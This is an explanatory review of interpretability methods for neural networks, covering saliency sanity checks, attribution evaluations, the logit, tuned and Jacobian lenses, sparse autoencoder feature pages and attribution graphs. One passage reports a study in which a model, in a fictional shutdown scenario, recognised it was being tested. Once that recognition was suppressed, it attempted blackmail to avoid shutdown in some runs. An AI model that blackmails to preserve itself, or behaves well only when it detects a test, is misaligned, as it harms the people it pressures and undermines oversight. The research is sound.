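In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests for such methods. They worked with saliency maps, which are heatmaps of how important each part of the input is, in their case each pixel of an image. In the first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top, and computed the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't be explaining what the network learned. In the second, they compared maps from a network trained on the right labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels.

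Plain gradients passed the test because their maps changed when the network's weights were randomized. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network and produces sharper pictures, did not change even when all the weights were random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which involves no training.

In one example using integrated gradients and gradient times input, a bird was still visible in the map after the researchers had randomized several blocks of the network, because the formula multiplies by the input. But the signs of the scores, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the answer, became unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

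That explanation suggests text might behave differently, and Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, found that it does. When they scrambled a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews, the similarity between its integrated gradients scores before and after scrambling fell to around zero. Embeddings have no visible outline to carry over, and adding up hundreds of entries per token removes most of the multiplication's effect. A failure on images is therefore weak evidence against using the same method on text.

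Yona and Greenfeld (2021) criticised the test itself in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Most of the original images show a single centred object, so a good map of a trained network and a map of a random one may both highlight that object. They trained a network on pairs of pictures, such as an espresso beside a baboon, where only one picture determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant picture for the trained network and both pictures for a random one, so it passed the test.

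*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) showed that a map of pure noise does extremely well on the test, because it changes completely every time. The paper also showed that scrambling part of a network may leave much of its behaviour intact. In a network with skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged, the logits before and after scrambling one layer were still clearly correlated, so a faithful map should stay similar too. The residual stream is such a connection, so the objection probably applies to transformers as well.

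Researchers still run the test, but with more modest aims. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats passing it as necessary but not sufficient. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it as a complementary check on image classifiers. It finds that scrambling the weights leaves one method's maps nearly identical by two measures of similarity but noticeably different by a third. A clear failure is a good reason to distrust a method for that kind of model and task, but a pass only shows that the map depends on the weights somehow.

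### Recent evidence on language models

Most recent evaluations of input attribution remove the highest-scoring tokens and measure how far the model's accuracy or confidence falls. *DMDIntel* (2026) reports that integrated gradients did well by this measure on a hate speech dataset because it picked out explicit slurs and target words, but that it tended to miss words whose importance depended on context. The paper promotes a rival method, but the finding is plausible and shows how a heatmap can score well while leaving out much of what the model used.

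Comparisons between methods can also be unfair. Some tests keep each token with a probability that depends on its score, so they keep more of the text for a method that gives every token a high score. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) proposes comparing methods only when they retain the same amount. Many evaluations are also small. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) covers six models but only seven prompts.

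*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct check on integrated gradients in current models, though it applies the method to changes inside the network instead of input tokens. The researchers gave two models, Gemma-4-E4B-it and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, descriptions of ethical disputes, with or without a suggestion that the author was in the wrong. They trained a small module to edit the residual stream at every token so that the model would predict the text of a fixed response as if the suggestion had been added or removed. They then scored each edit with integrated gradients and removed edits one at a time to see which ones mattered.

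The median rank correlation between the scores and the measured effects was 0.58 for Gemma and 0.68 for the DeepSeek model. Ranking the edits by size alone gave 0.36 and 0.53, so the gradients added information, but less than the first two figures suggest, especially for the DeepSeek model. Each correlation was computed from only ten edits, five of which the researchers had chosen for their high scores, so it is weak evidence of how well the method ranks edits of moderate importance.

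Many of the highest scores fell on tokens that a reader would probably ignore. In Gemma, 29.5% of four-space indent tokens scored in the top 5% of their texts. Im and colleagues treated this as a hypothesis and tested it by activation patching in the original models, without the trained module. Patching the question and these filler tokens recovered a substantial part of the suggestion's influence and sometimes changed the final answer.

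## Reading intermediate layers as words

Input attribution scores the tokens of the prompt but doesn't reveal the model's intermediate steps. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model presumably has to identify the animal as a spider, although "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. A lens can reveal such a step by translating the residual stream at one position after one layer into a ranked list of vocabulary tokens.

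The three best-known lenses all reuse the model's last step, which rescales the final vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. They differ in what they do to the intermediate vector before that step.

### The logit lens

The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, leaves the intermediate vector as it is. With h for the residual stream after some layer, norm for the final rescaling and W_U for the unembedding matrix:

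logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

This works because the residual stream has the same width after every layer. The result is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing to the stream.

*J-Space* (2026), a tutorial on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, demonstrates the method on Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The tutorial covers layers from 15 upward. In the lower layers of that range, the logit lens gives generic continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" follows at layer 29.

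Readouts usually get worse further from the output. The unembedding matrix fits the last layer's output vectors, but earlier layers change which directions represent which concepts as well as adding facts. An early vector may therefore contain "spider" in a form that the unembedding matrix turns into nonsense.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023 to correct for these changes. It has a learned matrix A and a learned vector b for each layer:

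tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(A h + b))

To train the lens, researchers run the model on ordinary text and adjust A and b to bring the lens's probabilities closer to the model's final output probabilities at the same position. They leave the model unchanged.

This makes the tuned lens the best of the three at predicting the output from an intermediate layer, but it also means the lens can show an answer the model has not yet computed. Suppose the vector at some layer contains only the information that the next word should be a colour. If the model usually outputs "red" in such cases, training will fit A and b to translate "a colour comes next" as "red", and the lens will display "red" before the model has computed which colour is right.

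*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The answer to one prompt is "red", which the model reaches by way of Mars. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onward (the paper rescales layer numbers to run from 0 to 100, so layer 38 is 38% of the way through the model). The intermediate words the researchers were looking for sometimes appeared lower in the tuned lens's list, behind predictions like this one.

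In the first third of the model, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from b, which is the same for every input. With b removed, the two lenses gave nearly identical readouts. A good forecasting score at those layers is therefore no evidence that the lens is reading anything in h.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026. It also uses one matrix per layer, but they calculate the matrix from derivatives instead of training it to match the output.

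A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. For a layer of GPT-2 small, it would have 768 rows and 768 columns, and each entry would be the rate at which one number in the final vector changes as one number in h increases. A small change to h at position t affects the final vector at position t and, through attention, the final vectors at later positions. The J-lens averages over all of these effects:

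J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t, over prompts and over positions t and t′ with t′ ≥ t

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

If J were the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens.

Suppose the residual stream has only two entries and the vocabulary only two tokens, "the" and "spider", with unembedding vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). The intermediate vector h is (3, 1). Ignoring the rescaling, the logit lens gives "the" a score of 3 and "spider" a score of 1. Suppose also that the later layers tend to convert the first entry into the second, so that J has the rows (0.2, 0) and (0.9, 1). Then J h = (0.2 × 3, 0.9 × 3 + 1 × 1) = (0.6, 3.7), so "the" scores 0.6 and "spider" scores 3.7. Most of the score for "spider" comes from the first entry of h, which the logit lens counts only toward "the".

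For their default lens, Gurnee and colleagues averaged across 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each, from text similar to models' training data. In their tests, a lens fitted on as few as 10 passages beat the other two. Varying the calculation in several ways made little difference. The lens for Sonnet 4.5 measures effects on the second-to-last layer, because including the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier.

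In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, explains why this method is less likely than a trained map to show conclusions that the model reaches only in later layers. A trained map can show them because it learns whatever correlates with a given state. This method instead uses a derivative, which measures the effect of adding a tiny amount of one direction. That amount is too small to trigger further steps, such as looking up the colour of Mars, so the readout should mostly reflect what the vector already contains.

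### What a word in the readout means

If a token ranks high in a J-lens readout, the vector at that position contains something that, on average across many contexts, makes the model more likely to output that token there or later. This differs from a prediction of the next token. Nanda gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Research on factual recall suggests that models retrieve facts about Jordan at the token "Jordan", before they process "sport". "Basketball" and "Chicago" may both be in the residual stream at that point, though neither is likely to be the next word.

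In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that they might have planted a thought in its activations and asked it to name the thought. They added the J-lens direction for "lightning" (the token's row of W_U J, which they call a lens vector) to the residual stream throughout the user's message. The model said "lightning" only where its reply called for the answer, so the vector made the word available without forcing the model to say it at the first opportunity.

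Ranks in a J-lens readout are easier to interpret than softmax values. J mixes effects on the current position with effects on many later ones, so the softmax values aren't the probabilities of any particular event.

Gurnee and colleagues measured how well each lens matched the model's real next-token probabilities. The J-lens did worst, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. They consider this desirable because the J-lens isn't meant to predict the output. That is reasonable, but it means some other test has to show that the lens works.

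The test uses six sets of prompts with known intermediate words that are neither in the prompt nor the predicted output. A lens succeeds if it ranks the word near the top at any layer. The J-lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step factual questions and word associations, and larger for the other four sets, which include arithmetic and planned rhymes. The tuned lens recovered almost none of the words in two of the sets, where the next token was a full stop or a line break. One would expect this from a lens that displays the next token. The test covers only intermediates that a researcher can name in advance with a single token, so it doesn't measure how often the other words in a readout are meaningful.

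### Reading a grid of layers and positions

Neuronpedia, a website that also has pages on individual features, hosts an interactive J-lens for open models. It provides fitted lenses for 36 models, the largest being a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Anthropic has released its code for fitting and applying the lens.

Gurnee and colleagues used a viewer that shows the top-ranked token for each layer and token position in a grid. Selecting a position shows the full ranked lists at every layer, and selecting a layer shows them at every position. The user can also "pin" a token such as "spider" to see a heatmap of its rank in every cell, which helps when the token ranks near the top but never first.

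A good way to start is to read one position through the layers from first to last. In roughly the first third of a model, the readouts are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether these layers contain nothing the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to read them, so noisy readouts there aren't evidence that the model hasn't started processing the problem.

Intermediate concepts appear in the middle layers. For the spider prompt on Gemma 3 4B, using Neuronpedia's lens for that model, *J-Space* reports that "spiders" appears from layer 21 and ranks first in layers 22 to 24. At layer 25 the readout shifts to "legs" and "claws". The logit lens didn't produce "spider" until after layer 26, so here the J-lens revealed the intermediate step several layers earlier.

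In the last few layers, the readout switches to the next token. Gurnee and colleagues give an example in which Sonnet 4.5 has to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while silently computing 3² − 2. At the token "ook", in the middle of "crookedly", the readout is first "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine", then "seven". In the final layers it becomes "edly", the rest of the word. A user who looked only at those layers would see nothing about arithmetic.

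Individual words in a readout are easy to overinterpret. When the model had processed only "shark" in a list of animals, the readout already contained "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". The vector probably represents something about sea creatures rather than a submarine specifically. Some readouts make no sense to anyone, and Gurnee and colleagues haven't measured how often this happens.

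The language of the top words can also be misleading. When Sonnet 4.5 answered a question in Chinese about the opposite of "small", the English word "big" appeared in the middle layers alongside the Chinese answer. Nanda points out that the scores of English tokens may vary more than those of other tokens, which would make them more likely to reach the top of any list. He still thinks the overall evidence favours the idea that Claude represents things in English by default.

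### Swapping one word for another

A readout suggests that the model is using "spider", but an intervention has to test it. Gurnee and colleagues mostly did this by swapping lens vectors. To replace "soccer" with "rugby", they measured how much of each lens vector the residual stream contained, exchanged the two amounts and left the rest of the stream unchanged. With V for the matrix whose two columns are the lens vectors, V⁺ for its pseudoinverse and c′ for the amounts in c in reverse order:

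c = V⁺ h

new h = h + V(c′ − c)

If the stream contained 4 units of "soccer" and 0.5 of "rugby", it would contain 0.5 and 4 after the swap.

In the first experiment, Sonnet 4.5 had to think of an item from one of fourteen categories, such as a sport or a country, and then name it. The researchers swapped the item it had chosen for another from the same category that had not been among its ten most likely answers. The new item reached the top five answers in 88% of trials.

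This result is less impressive than it sounds, because they had derived each lens vector from its effect on what the model says, and the task was to say a word. They therefore also tested vectors obtained without the lens. For each concept, they recorded the residual stream just before the model answered "Tell me about" that concept, then subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. They split the resulting concept vector into the best approximation they could build by adding positive amounts of 16 lens vectors, and the remainder.

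The researchers use the name "J-space" for the set of vectors that can be made by adding together a few lens vectors. The number must be kept small because a model has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so enough lens vectors could add up to almost any vector. The part of a concept vector inside the J-space accounted for only 6% to 7% of its variance, but swapping that part put the new item in the top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the part outside. Swapping the outside part had no effect when the researchers also prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

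They scaled all the swaps to the same size, which made the inside part much stronger relative to the outside part than it is in normal operation. The comparison shows which directions influence the model's answer more per unit of change, but not how much each part contributes when nobody intervenes.

The more interesting tests swap words that the model never outputs. For the prompt about legs, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from "8" to "6". Across 50 two-step factual questions, swapping the intermediate word produced the matching new answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swaps also affected planning. After "The soldier marched into the night", the model completed the couplet with "the coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" at every position changed the ending to "morning light", so the planned rhyme had influenced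 the word before it.

The lens vector for "spider" might contain some of the vector for "8". Replacing "spider" with "ant" would then also swap in some "6", and the result would not be evidence about intermediate steps. Gurnee and colleagues compared swaps of the intermediate word with swaps of the answer at different depths. The intermediate swap took effect about 17% of the model's depth earlier, which is hard to explain if both swaps work through the answer.

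Swaps also fail fairly often. To test whether different computations can use the same vector, the researchers replaced one country, month, animal or number with another in sixteen kinds of question, such as a country's capital, language or continent. The expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and badly for number words. Most failures occurred when the original word appeared only weakly in the readout, so this kind of test suits words with a strong readout better.

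Neuronpedia lets users try swaps in the browser. Its developers found it easy to make swaps too strong on smaller models, where selecting fewer layers gave better results.

### An outside review and tests on Qwen

Nanda wrote his review at Anthropic's request, but he works for a competitor, and his team reproduced the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He is convinced that models store intermediate results in directions that many parts of the network can use, and that the J-lens gives better access to them than the logit lens does. An arithmetic example particularly impressed him. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the results of the three steps, 21, 42 and 49, reached the top of the readout at successively later layers.

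His own replication doesn't fully rule out the objection about "spider" and "8". On some of the Qwen prompts he looked at, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate word. One possible explanation is that the model answers in a single step. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, it might combine a general "Frenchness" with the idea of a capital city to get Paris directly. He considers this unlikely, given the timing results on Claude, but those results don't rule it out for every prompt or model.

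Nanda expects the J-lens to be most useful for generating hypotheses about strange behaviour. He also expects many false positives, because the method makes errors or people misread the results. He wouldn't be surprised if it failed to help in any given investigation, but he says almost no existing interpretability technique does better.

Gurnee and colleagues describe an investigation where the lens did help. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a fictional scenario in which it could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive, and it never did so in 180 attempts. The J-lens readouts included "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, which suggested that the model behaved well partly because it had recognised a test. To check this, they removed the lens vectors for a list of such words. The share of responses in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail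 in 13 of the 180. The readouts had identified a real but partial cause, since the model still declined in the other 167 cases.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, fitted their own lens to Qwen3.6-27B, using 1,000 passages of 128 tokens. In a test on a riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", the lens carried "Italy", which isn't in the prompt, from one layer to another 39 layers later, even though over the same distance it agreed with the model's final top token only 2% of the time.

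They conclude that agreement with the final output isn't a valid test of a lens at layers far from the output. Across many layers, the effects of most directions vary from prompt to prompt and cancel out when averaged, but a few directions with consistent meanings remain. They accept a readout if it ranks a chosen word well above chance and intervening on that word's direction changes what the model does.

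### The failed test on GPT-2

An independent test on GPT-2 small and medium had much worse results, but it relied heavily on the kind of measure that Wang and Reid reject. It used 60 prompts to compare how highly the J-lens and the logit lens ranked the token the model would choose next. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium, with a near tie at the other. At early layers of GPT-2 small, the J-lens's median rank for that token was in the thousands, while the logit lens's stayed between 1 and 43.

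A lens that isn't meant to predict the next token should do badly here, and Gurnee and colleagues found the same ordering on Sonnet 4.5. The J-lens's poor result on a second measure is harder to dismiss. This measure covered the next five tokens instead of only the first, which should suit the J-lens better because the J-lens takes later positions into account. It still did worse than the logit lens at every distance. On GPT-2 small the gap was about 8 to 9 nats, so the J-lens gave those tokens probabilities thousands of times smaller than the logit lens did. On GPT-2 medium the gap grew from about 5 nats for the nearest token to about 7 for the furthest.

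The first lens used only 30 passages, compared with 1,000 in the original work. Refitting it on 150 hardly changed the result, but leaving out the first 32 positions of each passage improved the J-lens's average rank at early layers from about 8,300 to about 400. This was still much worse than the logit lens.

Token frequency complicates all such comparisons. In GPT-2, the final rescaling adds a fixed amount to each token's score, whatever the input, and both lenses include it. This amount had a correlation of about 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency, so a lens can score well just by favouring common tokens. Removing the fixed amount made both lenses look much worse, and in the first layer the logit lens's rank worsened from 43 to 910. But the logit lens still did better than the other lens at every layer of GPT-2 small.

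When only the largest 1% of the entries in J were kept, the J-lens beat the logit lens on rank at 7 of the 11 layers. But it produced only nine different top tokens across all 60 prompts, and all of them were filler such as commas. A good rank score can therefore be misleading, so anyone comparing lenses by rank should also look at the top tokens.

These results are good evidence against using the J-lens to forecast GPT-2's output. They are only weak evidence about its ability to find intermediate steps, since the test included no prompts with known intermediate words and no swaps. GPT-2 is also an unusually favourable case for the logit lens, which Belrose and colleagues found works reasonably well on it. Gurnee and colleagues studied mainly large models and don't know whether small ones organise their intermediate results in the same way. For someone studying the Mary sentence in GPT-2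 small, the logit lens is the safer starting point.

### How much better is it than the logit lens?

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, compared the two lenses on Minerva-7B-Instruct, a model trained mostly on Italian and English text. They asked it 125 questions containing false claims, such as "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?", and it answered 29 of them incorrectly. For each error, they checked whether the true name was among a readout's top ten tokens, which would suggest that the model had the right information but didn't use it.

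The main comparison covers layers between 61% and 94% of the model's depth. The J-lens found the true name in 25 of the 29 cases and the logit lens in 21.

| Depth | Found by J-lens | Found by logit lens | Only by J-lens | Only by logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–35% | 14 | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| 35–61% | 23 | 20 | 4 | 1 |
| 61–94% | 25 | 21 | 4 | 0 |
| 94–100% | 17 | 15 | 2 | 0 |

The J-lens is ahead in every row, but the rows cover the same 29 errors, so they aren't independent evidence. The lenses disagreed on only four cases in the main comparison. If both were equally good, all four would favour the same lens with probability 2 × 0.5⁴ = 0.125, so this could easily be chance. A standard significance test would have needed at least six disagreements, all favouring the same lens, to give a p-value below 0.05.

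The gap between the two lenses also depends on the cutoff. In the four disputed cases, the true name was at rank 8 or 9 with the J-lens and between ranks 17 and 21 with the logit lens. With a cutoff of 25 instead of 10, the logit lens would have found all four, and the J-lens's total would have stayed at 25. Davide and Collovà fitted their J-lens on only 100 passages, so a better fit might widen the gap. They give no false positive rate for either lens, so it isn't clear how often a true name would reach the top ten merely because it is related to the question.

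The choice of lens made no visible difference to the interventions in their study. They took the 25 cases that the J-lens had found and removed the direction of the false name from the residual stream. An automatic check found the true name in 13 of the new answers with the J-lens direction and in 12 with the logit lens direction. Two people read the J-lens answers and accepted 11 as real corrections, compared with none for a random direction. Gurnee and colleagues, however, found that swaps with J-lens vectors changed the answers of Claude models substantially more often than swaps with logit lens vectors. The two studies used different models and interventions, so they don't directly contradict each other.

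The logit lens needs no fitting, and Gurnee and colleagues themselves call it very useful in practice. A researcher can start with it in later layers, and use the J-lens when earlier layers matter or when the logit lens doesn't show an intermediate word they suspect is there.

### What the J-lens misses

The J-lens can find only content that tends to push the model towards particular words, but models also use information that doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages with lines of roughly equal length and asked it to continue them. The model broke its lines at about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length, but no numbers appeared in the readouts. Swapping the lens vectors of numbers in the forties with those of numbers in the sixties didn't move the line breaks either.

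When the model was asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared in the readout at twenty positions in one of the passages. The model answered "46", and the same swap changed its answer to "65". The model had the information in both cases, but it appeared in the readout only when the question required it. A word's absence from the readout is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information, or even that the information isn't affecting the output.

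A word can also appear in the readout without affecting the task. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared about equally often whatever the model had to do with the passage. When the task was to name a famous author in that language, an intervention that swapped "Spanish" for "French" changed the answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish after the swap. The readout alone would not have shown this difference.

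Some omissions come from the averaging. Wang and Reid studied Ouro, a model that runs through its 48 layers four times. A standard J-lens, aimed at the final output, showed little but punctuation in the first three passes. Lenses aimed at the end of each pass showed meaningful content from the second pass onward. Someone using only the standard lens could have concluded that the model did nothing of interest until the last pass.

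The J-lens also can't name a concept that takes several tokens to express, because it has only one vector per token. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, can appear only as "prompt" and "injection", and the user has to notice that the two belong together. A list of words doesn't contain the relations between them either. A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show whether the model has linked the number to the legs. Other concepts may have no obvious word, even if the model represents each with a single direction.

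## Feature dashboards and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train on a model's activations to find features, which are directions that each stand for one concept. Unlike a lens, the autoencoder isn't limited to the model's vocabulary. The features come without labels, so a person or another language model has to work out what each one represents.

### Splitting an activation into features

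One neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes single neurons hard to interpret, even though they would be a simpler unit to study. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because models represent more concepts than they have dimensions. Each concept gets its own direction, and the directions can overlap without much harm because only a few concepts are present at a time.

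An autoencoder tries to recover these directions. With x for the activation:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder (the upper line) turns x into a list z with one number per feature. In the simplest version, f replaces negative numbers with zero, and after training nearly all the entries in z are zero for any given token. The decoder (the lower line) multiplies each feature's direction, a column of W_dec, by its number in z and adds the results to get x̂, an approximation of x. z is much longer than x. For example, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 73,728 features for the 2,304 numbers in the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model.

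Training adjusts the matrices to reduce this loss, averaged over many activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ z_j

The squared distance measures how far x̂ is from x. The sum penalises feature activity, which pushes most features to zero, and λ sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity.

Suppose x is (3, 4) and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can reproduce x exactly with activations of 3 on (1, 0) and 4 on (0, 1), at a penalty of 7λ, or with an activation of 5 on (0.6, 0.8) alone, at a penalty of 5λ. The single feature gives the lower loss even if the model built x from two separate concepts, so a low loss doesn't guarantee that the features match the model's own.

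Many newer autoencoders drop the penalty and limit the number of active features instead. They still have well-known faults. Barez and colleagues list features that are never active, duplicate features, and features that change with the random seed used in training.

### Reading a feature page

Neuronpedia gives each feature a page with four main parts. The top activating texts are the passages in a large sample where the feature was most active, with the active tokens highlighted. A histogram shows how often each strength of activation occurred. The promoted tokens are those whose unembedding vectors have the largest dot products with the feature's direction. This is the logit lens calculation applied to a feature instead of a whole activation. The label is usually a short phrase written by a language model.

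Korznikov and colleagues produced labels by showing GPT-4o-mini up to 15 of a feature's top activating texts and asking for a concise description. They then gave the description to a separate copy of the model, along with 50 texts that activated the feature at various strengths and 50 random texts that didn't. The label's score was the share of the 100 texts that this copy classified correctly.

A label can score well on this test and still be much too broad. Suppose a feature is active only on the word "spoon" and its label is "kitchen objects". Few random texts mention kitchen objects, so someone using the label would correctly predict that the feature is inactive on nearly all of them. The test wouldn't reveal that "fork" doesn't activate the feature.

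Labels can also miss an obvious trigger. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) includes the top texts for a feature that was active on the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The automatic label describes nouns for people or entities with authority over something. The highlighted tokens show that this is wrong, so it is worth reading the examples before the label.

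### When the strongest examples mislead

Sometimes the examples suggest a convincing but wrong label. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied neurons in the final layer of BERT, an older Google model that produces a vector for each sentence. They ran hundreds of thousands of sentences through the model and looked at those that activated each neuron most.

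In a set of Quora questions, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs, such as "Mad World" by Tears for Fears. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In a sample of novels, the top sentences described people taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. A researcher with only one of these datasets would probably have been confident in the wrong label.

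Two researchers then annotated each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it came from the top of a neuron's list or was random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons and 14% of the random sets. But both also found a pattern in 82% of the sets from random directions, which there was no reason to expect the model to use. A clear pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences was therefore not evidence that the neuron was special. Across the four datasets, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

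Bolukbasi and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. Similar sentences have similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to be neighbours and to share a topic. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so different neighbours rank highest in each. The annotators contributed too, as some found patterns far more readily than others.

Some directions did have a stable meaning. In 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single dataset, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation increased. Only 1.9% of pairs followed this pattern in all four datasets, which is still far more than expected by chance.

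Researchers train sparse autoencoders partly to avoid such mixed neurons, so the figures for BERT don't carry over directly to features, but the same mistake still happens. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature in an Anthropic model that the researchers took to represent sums ending in 5, because a 5 tended to follow in the example texts. When they tested the feature on every addition of two numbers from 0 to 99, they found that it detects a narrower case, in which one number ends in 6 and the other in 9.

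### Better ways to check a label

One remedy is to sample texts across the feature's whole activation range, from more than one dataset. Ameisen and colleagues use feature pages that include examples at intervals between the maximum and zero. One feature they included in a group for the basketball player Michael Jordan was more active on the word "synergy" than on his name. Someone who saw only the top texts, or only a prompt about Jordan, might miss one of the feature's two meanings.

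Researchers should also look for counterexamples, both texts that fit the label but don't activate the feature and texts that activate it but don't fit. For the "Stark" feature, a sentence about a landlord and one about a "stark contrast" would quickly show whether the label is right. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature that seemed to mean "say 'during'" was active in only some of the contexts in which the model says it.

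Even a label that passes these checks describes only what triggers the feature. Sharkey and colleagues treat the feature's effect on later computation as a separate question. The promoted tokens hint at this effect, but they reflect only the feature's direct contribution to the logits. Ameisen and colleagues find them more informative for features in later layers.

Steering tests the effect directly. The researcher chooses a new activation z′ for the feature, changes x by the difference along the feature's direction d, and lets the model continue:

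new x = x + (z′ − z) d

Setting z′ to zero removes the feature, and setting it to a large value strengthens it. If a feature supposedly makes the model name a sport, raising its activation should raise the logits of several sports on prompts that the researcher didn't use to write the label. A random direction of the same length is a useful comparison, since a large enough change in any direction will affect the output. But steering can't confirm a label that describes what activates the feature, because a direction may reliably make a model talk about basketball even if the feature is also active on "synergy".

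### How an attribution graph works

A feature dashboard shows one feature across many texts, while an attribution graph shows how the features active on a single prompt influence each other and the next token. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic developed the attribution graph method, and a companion paper applies it to nine behaviours of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

They start with a replacement model, in which a network called a cross-layer transcoder stands in for all the MLPs. Like an autoencoder, a transcoder has an encoder and sparse features. But it takes the residual stream before an MLP as input and learns to predict the MLP's output, so its features replace a step of the computation instead of describing one activation. "Cross-layer" means that a feature in one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With a for the feature activations in layer k, the predicted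 output of the MLP in layer ℓ is:

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_(k ≤ ℓ) W_dec(k→ℓ) a_k

The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on a typical token.

The best replacement for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original in only 50% of cases, on prompts where the original was right but not very confident. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add the difference between each real MLP output and the replacement's prediction of it as a fixed correction. They also freeze the attention weights and the rescaling at their values from the original run. The corrected version reproduces the original's output on that prompt exactly, but it does so by construction, so the match isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way.

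The graph has four kinds of node: the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the candidate outputs, and error nodes for the corrections. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the method can't explain where they come from. With attention frozen, every edge is a simple product:

edge from s to t = a_s × w_(s→t)

Here a_s is the activation of the source feature, and w measures how strongly its output, after passing through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, pushes the target feature up or down. If a_s is 4 and w is 0.5, the edge has a strength of 2. The target feature's activation is calculated from the sum of its incoming edge strengths.

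Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the software removes nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. The default settings reduce the number of nodes about tenfold and lower the explained share of behaviour by about 20%. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, and one with 55 nodes scored 0.70. The researchers calculate this score inside the replacement model, so it differs from circuit faithfulness, which measures the behaviour of the original model.

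Finally, the researchers group similar features by hand. In the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", three features respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters here, so the researchers merge the three into one box in the diagram. They also tried clustering features automatically, but no method could produce all the groups they needed. The diagrams in such papers therefore depend partly on the researchers' judgement about which features belong together.

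### The sum 36 + 59

Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=". After grouping, the graph contains several parallel paths. One path handles the last digits. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a "_6 + _9" feature, which activates features for sums ending in 5. Other paths handle the approximate size of the numbers and lead to a feature for sums near 92. Near the output, the two kinds of information combine to give 95.

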